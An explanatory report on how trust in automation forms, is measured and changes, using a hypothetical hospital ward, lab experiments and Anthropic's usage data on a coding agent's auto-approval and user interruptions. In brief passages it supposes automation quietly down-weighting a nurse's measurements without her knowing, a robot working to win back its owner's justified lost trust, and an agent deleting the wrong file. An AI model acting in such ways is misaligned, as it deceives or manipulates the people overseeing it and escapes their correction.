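# How trust in automation is built and spreads in institutions of people and machines

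## What does it mean to trust a machine, and what is a mixed institution?

Trust in automation is a person's expectation that a machine will do its part when the person stands to lose something if it doesn't. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have investigated it since the 1980s, first with plant operators and pilots and more recently with people who use chatbots. A typical experiment pairs one person with one machine. But most automation is used in organisations, where several people depend on several machines and on each other, and the person who acts on a machine's output seldom chose or tested the machine.

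A hypothetical hospital ward has twelve beds, each with a monitor that sounds an alarm when the patient's heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a set range. Every hour, a triage program goes through the patients' records and ranks them by how likely they are to get worse. At night, two nurses answer the alarms and take measurements, one doctor covers this ward and two others, and the software vendor maintains the program from another city. The patients depend on all of these people and machines. The nurses depend on the alarms because they cannot watch twelve beds. The doctor depends on the ranking to decide whom to see first, and on the nurses to tell her when the ranking looks wrong. The ranking also depends on the nurses. If they enter a blood pressure three hours late, the program ranks the patient on a reading that is already three hours old. The vendor learns of errors only if someone on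 the ward reports them.

A mixed institution has lasting roles and rules under which people and automated systems both contribute to decisions or work. A nurse who looks up a dose on her own phone is a person using a tool. But if the hospital's protocol uses a triage program's score to decide who is seen first, the program has a role in the institution. Colleagues plan around it, and it keeps that role after the people who introduced it have left. In *Trust in automation* (2004), the review that most later work starts from, Lee and See define automation as any technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes", which includes simple threshold alarms as well as language models.

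### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Two slightly different definitions of trust dominate the literature. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), written with managers and employees in mind, defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions because it expects the other to do something important to it, whether or not it can monitor the other. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. They borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this model, the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is closer to an intention than to an attitude.

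The definitions all include an expectation and exposure to the consequences if it is not met, which is enough to describe trust on the ward. To trust a person or machine is to expect it to do its part when one would bear the consequences if it did not. An alarm on an empty bed requires no trust because nobody is exposed to harm if it fails.

Reliance is the act of letting the machine do the task or following its advice. According to Mayer and colleagues, a person relies on another party if her trust in it is greater than the risk she perceives in the situation. So a nurse with one fixed level of trust in the triage program may let it decide whose dressing she changes first, but not whether she can skip a check on a patient just back from surgery, because she sees more risk in skipping the check.

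Trustworthiness is how far the trusted party actually does its part, whatever anyone believes about it. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, observes that some papers use the word in this way, as an objective property of the machine, while others mean only the user's judgement of it. Mayer and colleagues lean towards the second usage, since their model is based on how much ability, benevolence and integrity the trusting person perceives. We need the objective sense to ask whether trust is deserved, because otherwise we have nothing to compare the judgement with.

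### From people to machines

Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust covers only trust in a party that seems to act with volition. They did not write about machines, but their definition, strictly read, excludes them. By their account, a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain takes a risk but does not trust the weather. Is a heart monitor more like a colleague or more like the weather?

Research on trust in automation began by treating it like trust between people. Lee and See recount that Sheridan argued from 1975 on that trust might mediate how people relate to automation, as it does how they relate to each other. In the 1980s the psychologist Bonnie Muir developed this idea into a theory by combining two accounts of trust between humans. The sociologist Bernard Barber had listed what people expect of each other, including technical competence and a duty to put another's interests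 first, and psychologists who studied couples had described trust as growing from predictability through dependability to faith. With Neville Moray, Muir later tested the theory on operators of a simulated process plant, who could control it by hand or leave it to the automation. Part of the theory held up well, since operators could rate their trust in a machine and the ratings mostly followed how competent they thought it was. But faith came first and predictability last, the reverse of the order the theory predicted.

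Lee and See then recast the grounds for trusting a person as grounds for trusting a machine. Ability became performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity became process, meaning how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence became purpose, meaning why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that. This last translation is awkward because an alarm has no goodwill, though the people behind it may. A vendor that sets alarm thresholds very low, so that nobody can blame it for a missed emergency, protects itself but leaves nurses with more false alarms. A nurse who works this out learns something about the monitor's purpose that she couldn't have learned from its accuracy record.

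### Relying without trust, trusting without relying

Lee and See wrote that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they do not. That tendency is plausible, but it has large and common exceptions. A night nurse may think the monitors are poor and still leave eleven patients to them while she attends to the twelfth. She has no alternative, and her low opinion of the monitors doesn't reduce her exposure to their failures. On a quiet night with two patients, she may ignore a triage program she thinks excellent because she can see for herself who is sicker. Lee and See also point out that operators may lack the time to switch on automation they trust, or find it not worth the effort.

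Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, found both exceptions in the same people. They interviewed eight computer science graduate students, who compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students trusted teaching assistants but avoided asking them, for fear of looking incompetent or being a nuisance. They distrusted the AI and used it constantly. One called it "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers recorded what students said they did rather than observing them. Still, it is easy to believe that the students trusted the source more likely to be right but used the one that was available and would not judge them.

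Institutions can also give people a reason to rely on a machine without much personal trust in it. A nurse on her first shift doesn't know how the monitors have performed in the past, but she uses them because they are covered by certification, audits and liability rules. This institutional assurance can replace her own experience, much as people accept an engineer's work because engineers are trained and regulated.

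### Too much trust, too little, and the wrong use

Over-trust is trusting a system more than its reliability warrants, and under-trust is trusting it less. Calibration is how closely trust matches reliability, while resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes the cases the machine gets right from those it gets wrong. This report uses "under-trust" where Lee and See use "distrust", because a person can be right to distrust an unreliable machine.

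Trusting a machine too much or too little is an attitude, and it may lead to errors in how people use the machine. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named these errors. Misuse is overreliance, such as failing to monitor a system that needs monitoring. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could help. In Lee and See's example, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them. Parasuraman and Riley also define abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without regard to how this affects the people left working around it.

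Over-trust often produces misuse, and under-trust often produces disuse, but disuse can also occur when trust is well calibrated. False alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley name as a common cause of disuse, can have this effect. Suppose the ward's monitors take 1,000 readings in a night, and 2 of them come from real emergencies. The alarm sounds for both, and also for 5 percent of the other 998 readings, which makes about 50 false alarms. The manufacturer can truthfully say that the monitor is right on 95 percent of readings, but only 2 of the 52 alarms the nurse hears are real. If she expects each alarm to be false, she will be right about 25 times in 26, so her trust in a sounding alarm is low and well calibrated. If she stops answering alarms, that is still disuse, and a patient may die as a result. The fault lies with whoever set the alarm threshold without considering how rare emergencies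 are, and encouraging her to trust the monitor would not fix it.

Misuse without over-trust is just as possible. The student at two in the morning expected the AI to get the mathematics wrong.

### How researchers measure trust, and why the measures disagree

Trust is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it, usually by asking people. One established questionnaire is the twelve-item Trust in Automation Scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) reports that McGrath and colleagues validated it for current AI applications and derived a three-item short form. Scores on both versions changed when the experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on the system, which is not the same as actually relying on it.

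The second method is to watch what people do. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020) lists the usual signs: whether a person chooses manual or automatic operation, how high a level of automation she selects, and whether she accepts the machine's advice. A stricter version measures how much she puts at risk. Mayer and colleagues wanted researchers to measure risk-taking from actual behaviour and to count monitoring against it, since someone who keeps checking has not risked much. On the ward, that means recording how long a nurse leaves a patient fresh from surgery to the monitor alone, and how often she goes back to look. A third method uses physiological measures such as gaze, heart rate and brain activity. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews all three.

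These methods give different results, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that had measured both trust and dependence (its word for reliance) and found that on average the correlation across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied the machine's reliability, increasing it raised trust ratings twice as fast as dependence. The correlation varies widely between studies. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (2024) cites one study that found a strong relationship between ratings and behaviour, and others in which the two diverged so much that one team coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox".

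Recent experiments with AI advice gave results in between. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow the AI's advice. They were also less likely to consult the underlying evidence, though the score accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in that behaviour. Some link was to be expected, because the questionnaire covered intentions as well as beliefs, and intentions are closer to behaviour than attitudes are. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) separated several kinds of trust in a conversational AI. Only trust in its competence predicted whether people relied on it, and that effect (a standardised coefficient of 0.21) was less than half that of their prior opinion (0.48).

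Some of the gap between attitude and action is real, and better instruments would not remove it, because workload, time pressure and self-confidence also affect whether people act on their trust. The instruments also contribute to the gap. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (2026) notes that many questionnaires mix items about attitude with items about intention, and that two people may make the same yes-or-no decision to rely even if one has high trust and the other low. Patton and Wickens's correlation also compares different people. A nurse who is wary by temperament may answer every alarm while a trusting colleague answers few, but it does not follow that either would act like the other if her own trust changed.

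Findings about how people rate a machine do not by themselves establish how they use it, or vice versa. Records of deployed AI systems need particular care because they contain only behaviour. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that conversation logs show what users say next but leave their private beliefs largely unobserved.

### Least trusted, least reliable, least trusting

People often assume that a group is only as good as its weakest member. If the same is true of trust, the least trusted participant determines how well a mixed institution works. To test this claim, we first have to know who that participant is, and on the ward there are at least three candidates.

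The least trusted participant is the person or machine that the others least expect to do its part, which may not be the least reliable one, meaning the one that does its part least often. On the ward, the least trusted is probably the monitor, because it has given so many false alarms. The triage program has a clean screen and a good reputation, but if half of its measurements arrive late, it may be wrong more often than anyone suspects. Nurses lose time checking the monitor by hand because they distrust it, but misplaced trust in the program does more harm because nobody checks it.

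The least trusting participant is the one who expects least of the others. Suppose it is the doctor, who came from another hospital last month and repeats every measurement herself. Mayer and colleagues call the underlying trait propensity to trust and treat it as stable within a person. Hoff and Bashir (2015), in a review also titled *Trust in automation*, call it dispositional trust and distinguish it from trust that depends on the situation or on learning. General suspicion does not necessarily make a person more vigilant. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability was constant, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4 percent of its failures, while people with a weak tendency detected 18.7 percent. This is only one result, and Lee and See call it unexpected.

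The least trusting participant may also be a machine. Sheridan proposes, without data so far, that automation could model how dependable each user is and disable some options for users it rates poorly. A triage program that gave less weight to one nurse's measurements, perhaps without her ever knowing, would be doing something similar.

Three questions matter for such a ward. How does a nurse's trust in a machine build up from her own night shifts with it and from what her colleagues tell her? How closely does that trust match what the machine can do? And does the least trusted participant determine how well the ward works, or does more depend on the least reliable one, or on the rules that connect the participants?

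## How does trust change from one interaction to the next?

Most studies of trust in automation measure it once, with a questionnaire at the end of a session. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this the "snapshot" view, and it can easily mislead. Suppose two nurses both rate their trust in a monitor at 6 out of 10 after a month. One started at 9 and lost confidence when the monitor missed an emergency, while the other started at 3 and has slowly gained confidence. A manager who saw only the final ratings would expect the two to behave alike next month. To track these changes, researchers ask people to rate their trust after every use of the machine, which shows how each success or failure affected it.

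### Lee and Moray's pasteurisation plant

In 1992 John Lee and Neville Moray measured how trust changed from trial to trial in a simulated pasteurisation plant. Yang, Schemanske and Searle describe the experiment in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Each participant ran two pumps and a heater, and could work each of them by hand or leave it to the automation. Over three days, participants did 10 trials for practice and 50 for the experiment itself, and after each one they rated their trust on a ten-point scale. On trials 26 and 40 a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell steeply after each fault.

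Both the fall and the recovery took more than one trial. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), covers four experiments with a plant of this kind. In the first, a fault affected trust over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. Lee and Moray therefore predicted trust on each trial from trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred.

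Lee and Moray also wanted to know when operators would take over by hand. Low trust alone does not determine this, because an operator who thinks the automatic pump is poor may think her own pumping is worse. In their 1994 paper, they found that operators used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and took over when their self-confidence was higher. In Lee's second experiment, a model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variation in use of the three automatic controllers. A third experiment gave the same result with different faults, and the individual biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes towards automation.

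These figures look very different from the low correlation that Patton and Wickens found across people. The plant experiments followed the same operators from trial to trial and measured self-confidence as well as trust. But some of the predictive power comes from habit. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, note that operators' use of the automation also depended on how much they had used it before.

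Gao and Lee turned the comparison between trust and self-confidence into a rule for switching. An operator's preference for automatic control is her trust minus her self-confidence:

$$P = T - SC$$

The operator leaves automatic control only when P falls below a threshold of −θ, and returns only when P rises above +θ. Between the two values she stays in her current mode. Gao and Lee checked the rule against data from 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice plant for 38 trials of four minutes each, trying to produce as much juice as possible without burning it. In some blocks of trials the automatic control developed faults that grew steadily worse, and in others the manual control did. Within a single trial, people mostly stayed in one mode, as a threshold would produce. With θ at 0.27, the model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance across the four experimental conditions. In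 the condition where Gao and Lee tried other values, removing the threshold reduced this to 6 percent. However, they chose several of the model's settings to fit these same data, so the high percentages show that the rule can describe the operators' behaviour but not that it would have predicted it.

If the rule is right, reliance lags behind trust. A nurse who has switched to checking a patient by hand would not go back to the monitor until she thinks it is clearly better than her own checks.

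A person who stops using a machine may never find out that it has improved. Gao and Lee distinguish machines whose performance people can see all the time from machines whose performance they can see only by using them. An air traffic controller can watch how the radar is doing even when she doesn't accept its information, but nobody can tell whether a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it. In their model, a person who stops using the second kind of machine gets no new information about it, and her belief drifts back towards her initial opinion, even if the machine has since been repaired.

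Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. In Lee's fourth experiment, operators likewise looked more often at automation they distrusted. So the evidence people collect about a machine depends on what they already think of it. They may overlook the failures of a machine they trust, and if they switch off a machine they distrust, they may never see it succeed.

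Muir and Moray's finding that faith comes first looks doubtful. When Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the study with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

### A model that counts successes and failures

Guo and Yang's model is simpler than Gao and Lee's because it covers only trust and leaves out the decision to rely. It treats a person's trust as a variable with a Beta distribution, a spread of probability over the values from 0 (no trust) to 1 (complete trust). Two positive numbers, a and b, fix the shape of the distribution. Good experience accumulates in a and bad experience in b, and the model's prediction of trust is the mean:

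$$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Each success increases a by s, and each failure increases b by f. Four numbers therefore describe a person: her starting values of a and b, and her values of s and f. The rule includes only what she sees for herself, and would need more terms to include what colleagues tell her.

Suppose a nurse starts with a = b = 2, and that s = 1 and f = 2, so a failure counts double.

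| Experience with the machine | a | b | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first use | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| After 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.857 |
| After 1 failure | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| After 12 more successes | 24 | 4 | 0.857 |

One failure has undone more than the gain from the last five successes, and she needs twelve more successes to regain her earlier level of trust. If the same failure had come after 100 successes, her trust would have fallen only from 0.981 to 0.962, but recovery would have taken 102 successes. In this model, the number of successes needed to recover from a failure is (f/s) × (a/b), where a and b are the values just before the failure. A long record of success therefore makes the loss of trust smaller but the recovery slower.

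Guo and Yang built the model to have three properties of trust reported in earlier experiments. Trust is continuous, since each new value starts from the old a and b. Failures usually weigh more than successes, provided f is larger than s. Trust also stabilises, because each new experience is a smaller share of the total. Because Guo and Yang designed the model this way, it is evidence that people's trust has these properties only if it predicts the trust people report.

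Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people in an earlier experiment. Each participant steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, but could see only one task's display at a time. An imperfect detector, with reliability set at 70, 80 or 90 percent, reported whether there was a threat. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For each participant, the researchers estimated typical values of a, b, s and f from the other 38, then adjusted them to fit that participant's ratings on the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. They then used the model to predict the remaining ratings.

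Guo and Yang's model had an average error (root mean square) of 0.072 on the scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for another model, Optimo. Guo and Yang had removed the behavioural information that the other two models normally use, such as when the person steps in, so that all three relied on the machine's record. They did not test the simpler rule of repeating the person's last rating, which might have done quite well because trust moved little once it had settled. Their model's error rose from 0.059 when people reported their trust every second trial to 0.085 when they reported it every 25 trials.

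Most people had a larger fitted f than s. On average, they started with more a than b, which means they began with a favourable view of the drones.

Some people did not behave like this. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three groups: "Bayesian decision makers", who roughly followed the model; "oscillators", whose trust swung up and down without settling; and "disbelievers", who reported constantly low trust. Four of the 39 people gave ratings near the bottom of the scale almost throughout. The model's own prediction error was one of the two sorting criteria, so the oscillators may be little more than people whose trust the model predicts badly. The disbelievers' low trust is harder to dismiss as a product of the model's errors. A better monitor will not win the trust of a disbeliever who works on the ward, at least not within 100 uses.

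The model also assumes that the machine's reliability never changes, as Guo and Yang acknowledge. This is a serious restriction for software that its vendor updates. If an update left the triage program wrong half the time after the nurse's 100 successes, the model predicts that her trust would take about 53 more cases to fall to 0.7. Her trust would respond much sooner in Gao and Lee's model, where old trust fades at a fixed rate. At the rate they used, a trust level from five steps ago keeps about 3 percent of its weight. The drones' reliability was constant, which suits a model that never discounts old experience, while the orange juice plant had faults that grew from trial to trial. People may well do some of both, relying on a long record until something convinces them that the machine has changed.

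### How much more do failures weigh?

Failures were rare in the early experiments. Lee and Moray used two in 50 trials, and another study that Yang and colleagues describe used one or two after 20 successes. A rare failure might shake people's trust simply because it is rare, so Yang and colleagues used an aid that failed often.

Seventy-five people viewed 150 pictures and then took a test with 40 pairs, each with one picture they had seen and one they hadn't. For each pair, participants chose a picture, saw which one an image recognition program recommended, and made a final choice. They then learned whether their final choice was right and marked their trust in the program on a line, which the researchers converted to a score from 0 to 100. The program was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group.

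| First answer | Program's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |

Bad advice lowered trust roughly three times as much as good advice raised it. Yang and colleagues conclude that failures affect trust more than successes do, even when failures are as frequent as in the 70 percent group, which had 12 in 40 trials.

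Even someone with no bias against failures would build trust in a good machine slowly and lose it quickly, so this pattern in the ratings doesn't show that people are biased. If the nurse with a = 12 and b = 2 weighs successes and failures equally, so that s and f are both 1, one more success raises her trust by about 0.01 and a failure lowers it by about 0.06. She expected a success, so she learns little from seeing one. In Guo and Yang's equations, with equal weights, a failure moves trust more than a success whenever a exceeds b. Better evidence of a real bias is that the fitted f exceeded s for most of the drone operators, since that comparison already allows for how much trust they had.

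The size of f has a lasting effect in the model. If a machine succeeds with probability r, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{rs}{rs + (1-r)f}$$

With equal weights this is r. If failures count double, trust settles at 0.82 for a machine that is right 90 percent of the time, 0.67 for one that is right 80 percent of the time, and 0.54 for 70 percent. In the picture experiment, average trust after the last trial was 82, 74 and 57 out of 100 for the same three reliabilities. The resemblance is suggestive, but the double weight is only the one from the worked example, individuals varied widely around these averages, and a person who marks 57 on a line does not necessarily expect the program to be right 57 percent of the time.

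The table also shows that people judged the program partly by the result of its advice. When they had been right at first and the program then gave bad advice, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they followed it and 3.7 if they overrode it, although the program's error was the same. On the ward, a false reading should therefore reduce a nurse's trust less if she catches it in time than if it affects the patient.

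Participants' own performance also affected how much their trust changed. Good advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the participant had been wrong and by only 1.2 when she already had the answer. There was weaker evidence that errors on easy tasks do extra damage. When the final answer was wrong, bad advice lowered trust by 5.0 points if the participant had got the answer right by herself and by 4.2 if she hadn't, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Such an effect would make sense, because a nurse who sees an alarm sound for a patient who is sitting up and eating breakfast may doubt the monitor on patients she can't judge so easily. That inference is less safe for software than for a human colleague. Someone who can't take a pulse probably can't read a heart tracing either, but software can fail at tasks people find easy and still do well at ones they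 find hard.

In the worked example, a failure on the first use lowers trust from 0.50 to 0.33, a loss of 0.17, compared with a loss of 0.11 when it comes after ten successes. But if ten successes follow the early failure, trust ends at 0.75 either way, because the model adds up experiences without regard to their order. An early failure therefore has no lasting effect on someone who keeps using the machine. However, a nurse whose trust has fallen to 0.33 may stop consulting the triage program, and if she can judge it only by using it, she won't see the ten successes that would have raised her trust again. This gives hospitals a reason to run a new program for a few weeks, with nurses recording how it does, before anyone is allowed to give up on it.

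### Do people forgive machines less than people?

Many people shrug off a wrong turn they chose themselves, but lose confidence in a satnav that makes the same mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) proposed that people commonly judge a machine's mistake more harshly than the same mistake by a person, and that this helps to explain why they so often prefer human forecasts to more accurate statistical ones.

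In the first of their five studies, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done, from data such as test scores and interview quality. They could also use a statistical model built on the same kind of data. One group first made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were, a second saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Each participant then chose whether her own forecasts or the model's would determine her pay for all ten of the next students, at a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

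The other studies varied this design, with more than 2,000 further participants in the final samples. The model outperformed the humans in all five studies, but people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often than people who had not. This was true even of those who had watched it beat the human. In one of the other studies the human forecaster was another participant, so people's pride in their own work does not fully explain the effect.

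The groups that had not seen the model's forecasts knew it only from a description of it as sophisticated and the work of "thoughtful analysts". If the description led them to expect near perfection, seeing the model miss would lower anyone's opinion of it. That can explain some of the loss of confidence, but it does less to explain why people who saw both sets of forecasts side by side would still bet on the worse one. To make that choice, people must either forgive human errors more readily or, in the terms of the Beta model, have a larger f for machines than for people.

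In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) suspected that people judge whatever is new harshly, and that in most studies the algorithm is new. In their first study, 594 people read about a college where either an admissions officer or an algorithm had missed 16 of 30 applicants who would fail to graduate. Half of them read that human officers were the established method, in use for ten years and at 85 percent of institutions. The other half read the same about algorithms. All of them rated how serious and worrying the error was on a scale from 1 to 6.

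| Established method | Algorithm's error | Human's error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human officers | 5.01 | 4.23 | 0.78 |
| Algorithms | 4.91 | 4.60 | 0.31 |

When algorithms were the established method, the difference shrank by more than half but didn't disappear. It shrank mostly because readers were clearly harsher on a human when the human was the exception; they were barely more lenient towards the established algorithm. Across this study and a second one on loudspeaker quality control, the framing had its strongest effect on which decision-maker people recommended for the future, and in some cases it turned the bias against the humans. However, the readers had no stake in the outcome, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues' participants stood to lose money. Tariq and colleagues also measured blame more than trust.

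If this explanation is right, a new triage program will lose more trust after an error than a doctor who makes the same one, and some of that difference should fade as people get used to the program. Field data is needed to show how opinion changes over months and years.

There is less evidence that people dislike algorithms as such. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) ran a preregistered online experiment in which people evaluated answers to economics questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. This is compatible with the claim by Dietvorst and colleagues, which concerns people who have watched an algorithm make mistakes. But it suggests that "algorithm aversion" is a poor name for the effect, since people may have nothing against the algorithm until it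 errs.

### Repairing trust after a failure

In the Beta model, only further successes restore trust after a failure. People can also restore trust in each other by apologising, explaining what went wrong or promising that it won't happen again. A vendor can program a system to display any of these messages. The model doesn't include them, but it can be used to work out how much they would be worth in restoring trust.

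Suppose an apology persuaded the nurse to count one failure at half its usual weight, so that b grew by 1 instead of 2. After her first ten successes, the failure would then lower her trust from 0.857 to 0.80 instead of 0.75, and she would need six successes to recover instead of twelve. To measure such an effect, an experimenter would have to give two groups the same sequence of successes and failures and show the apology to only one of them. Otherwise, trust restored by the machine's later successes could be mistaken for an effect of the apology.

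Explaining an error could help people judge when to trust a machine, which is more useful than only limiting the loss of trust. If the nurse learns that the monitor gives false readings when the finger sensor slips, she can check the sensor and go on trusting the other readings. Her resolution would improve because she could now tell which readings to doubt. Her average trust might hardly change, so a model that describes trust with a single number could not show the improvement.

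A promise to fix a fault becomes risky when failures repeat. Three failures in a row lower the nurse's trust from 0.857 to 0.75, then 0.67, then 0.60. Each failure lowers trust less than the one before because a failure is less surprising in the model after earlier ones. If the vendor promised after the first failure that it had fixed the fault, the second should lower trust more than these figures show, since it is evidence against the vendor as well as the monitor, and the nurse would probably give a third promise no weight.

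Letting people correct the machine may do more than any message. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) again had people choose between their own forecasts and an imperfect algorithm's, with money at stake. People were willing to use the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This finding is about reliance, and people may accept a forecast they can adjust without expecting any more of the algorithm. But people who keep using the algorithm also keep seeing how it performs, which those who have abandoned it may not.

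Guo and Yang suggest that a home robot could detect an unexpected drop in its owner's trust and respond with a strategy to win it back. This would help if the owner had overreacted to a single error. But if her trust fell because the robot had become less reliable, the strategy would reverse a justified drop.

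## How does trust build up over months and years of real use?

Lee and Moray followed their operators for three days, and Guo and Yang modelled trust over 100 trials, but a nurse may work with the same monitors for ten years. In that time the vendor updates the software, the hospital finds new uses for it, and nurses who can't stand the monitors take jobs elsewhere. Laboratory experiments leave these changes out. Records of deployed systems include them, but the changes happen at once, so it is hard to tell which ones altered people's behaviour.

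Software developers have left detailed records of this kind. Claude Code is a coding agent sold by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, and the program reads files, writes code and runs commands until it finishes, it stops to ask a question, or the developer interrupts it. By default it asks her permission before each action, but she can switch on full auto-approval, which lets it act without asking.

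Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares people who have used the program for different numbers of sessions. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which one might not expect, given that Muir and Moray's operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops), and more experienced users interrupted about 9 percent.

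### Why people who delegate more also interrupt more

Suppose the agent needs 20 actions to finish a task, and the fourteenth would delete the wrong file. A new user reads each request for permission and refuses the fourteenth. Her refusal doesn't count as an interruption, because the agent was already waiting for her answer. An experienced user with auto-approval on gets no requests, so she has to watch the agent and stop it herself, which adds to the interruption rate even though she caught the same error.

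Anthropic's explanation is essentially that, with experience, people stop approving each action and start stepping in when something goes wrong. Similarly, a hospital nurse who used to check every ranking from the triage program might begin to accept the rankings and phone the doctor only when one looks odd. A manager who judged her trust by counting the phone calls would think it had fallen, because she now makes more of them.

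The switch to auto-approval probably doesn't account for the whole rise in interruptions, and experienced users probably interrupt more for other reasons as well. If the switch were the only cause, people would interrupt a fixed share of turns in each mode, however experienced they were. For the average to rise from 5 to 9 percent while auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 percent, those shares would have to be 1 percent under manual approval and 21 percent under auto-approval. A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely. Separate interruption rates for each mode would show whether experience also has an effect.

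It would also help to know how long experienced users' turns are, because a longer turn gives more opportunities to interrupt. If their turns lasted nearly twice as long, the number of interruptions per minute would hardly have changed.

Users can interrupt an agent for reasons other than distrust. Anthropic had Claude, the model behind the program, sort 500,000 interruptions by their apparent reason. In 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 7 percent, the user wanted to take the next step herself. In a further 7 percent, she had enough help to carry on alone, and may have thought very highly of the agent.

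### Did anyone come to trust the agent more?

Use of auto-approval rose gradually as users gained experience, which Anthropic takes as a sign that trust accumulates steadily. But the average would also rise gradually if each user switched auto-approval on once and left it on, some in their fifth session and others in their four-hundredth.

The average could rise without anyone changing if the people who stay differ from those who leave. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If all 20 reach 750 sessions but only 30 of the 80 do, auto-approvers make up 20 of the remaining 50, or 40 percent. This example is extreme, but the users at the far end of Anthropic's curve are certainly unusual. Everyone in the comparison signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions took an average of about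 five a day. These users may well have been more willing than most, even in their first week, to let the agent run.

Anthropic's article doesn't discuss this possibility, but it would be easy to check by looking at the first 50 sessions of only the people who reached 750. If they auto-approved 20 percent of those early sessions, their behavior changed, whereas 40 percent would mean the curve mostly shows which users stayed.

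The default setting also affects the curve. Auto-approval is off by default, so some of the rise may just be new users discovering a setting they already wanted, as Anthropic acknowledges. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capabilities. If Anthropic had shipped the program with auto-approval on, the curve might have started high and fallen as the agent deleted users' files. The 20 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how much new users trust the agent. A change in the default during the study would be a different problem, because it would affect new and experienced users on the same date, but the article mentions no such change.

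The difference could also come from the models, which improved during the same months. Because everyone in the comparison joined after the same date, the sessions of highly experienced users come from later in the period, when the agent was better. Anthropic's evidence against this explanation uses a different measure, the length of the longest turns (the top one in a thousand). It grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and early January, without jumping whenever a new model came out. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because people may need weeks to notice that a model has improved, and if reliance lags behind trust, as in Gao and Lee's model, their behaviour would change even later.

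Improvements in the models don't easily explain the interruptions, because people should have less reason to stop an agent that makes fewer mistakes. That seems to have happened among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Harder tasks could explain both trends. People interrupted the agent more often on more complex tasks, and approving every step becomes tedious when there are hundreds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the work did change across about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent, and the average session's estimated value on a freelance market rose by 27 percent. But a developer who used to ask for one line and now asks for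 a whole program is relying on the agent more, and has more to lose if it makes a mistake, so harder tasks may be partly a result of growing trust.

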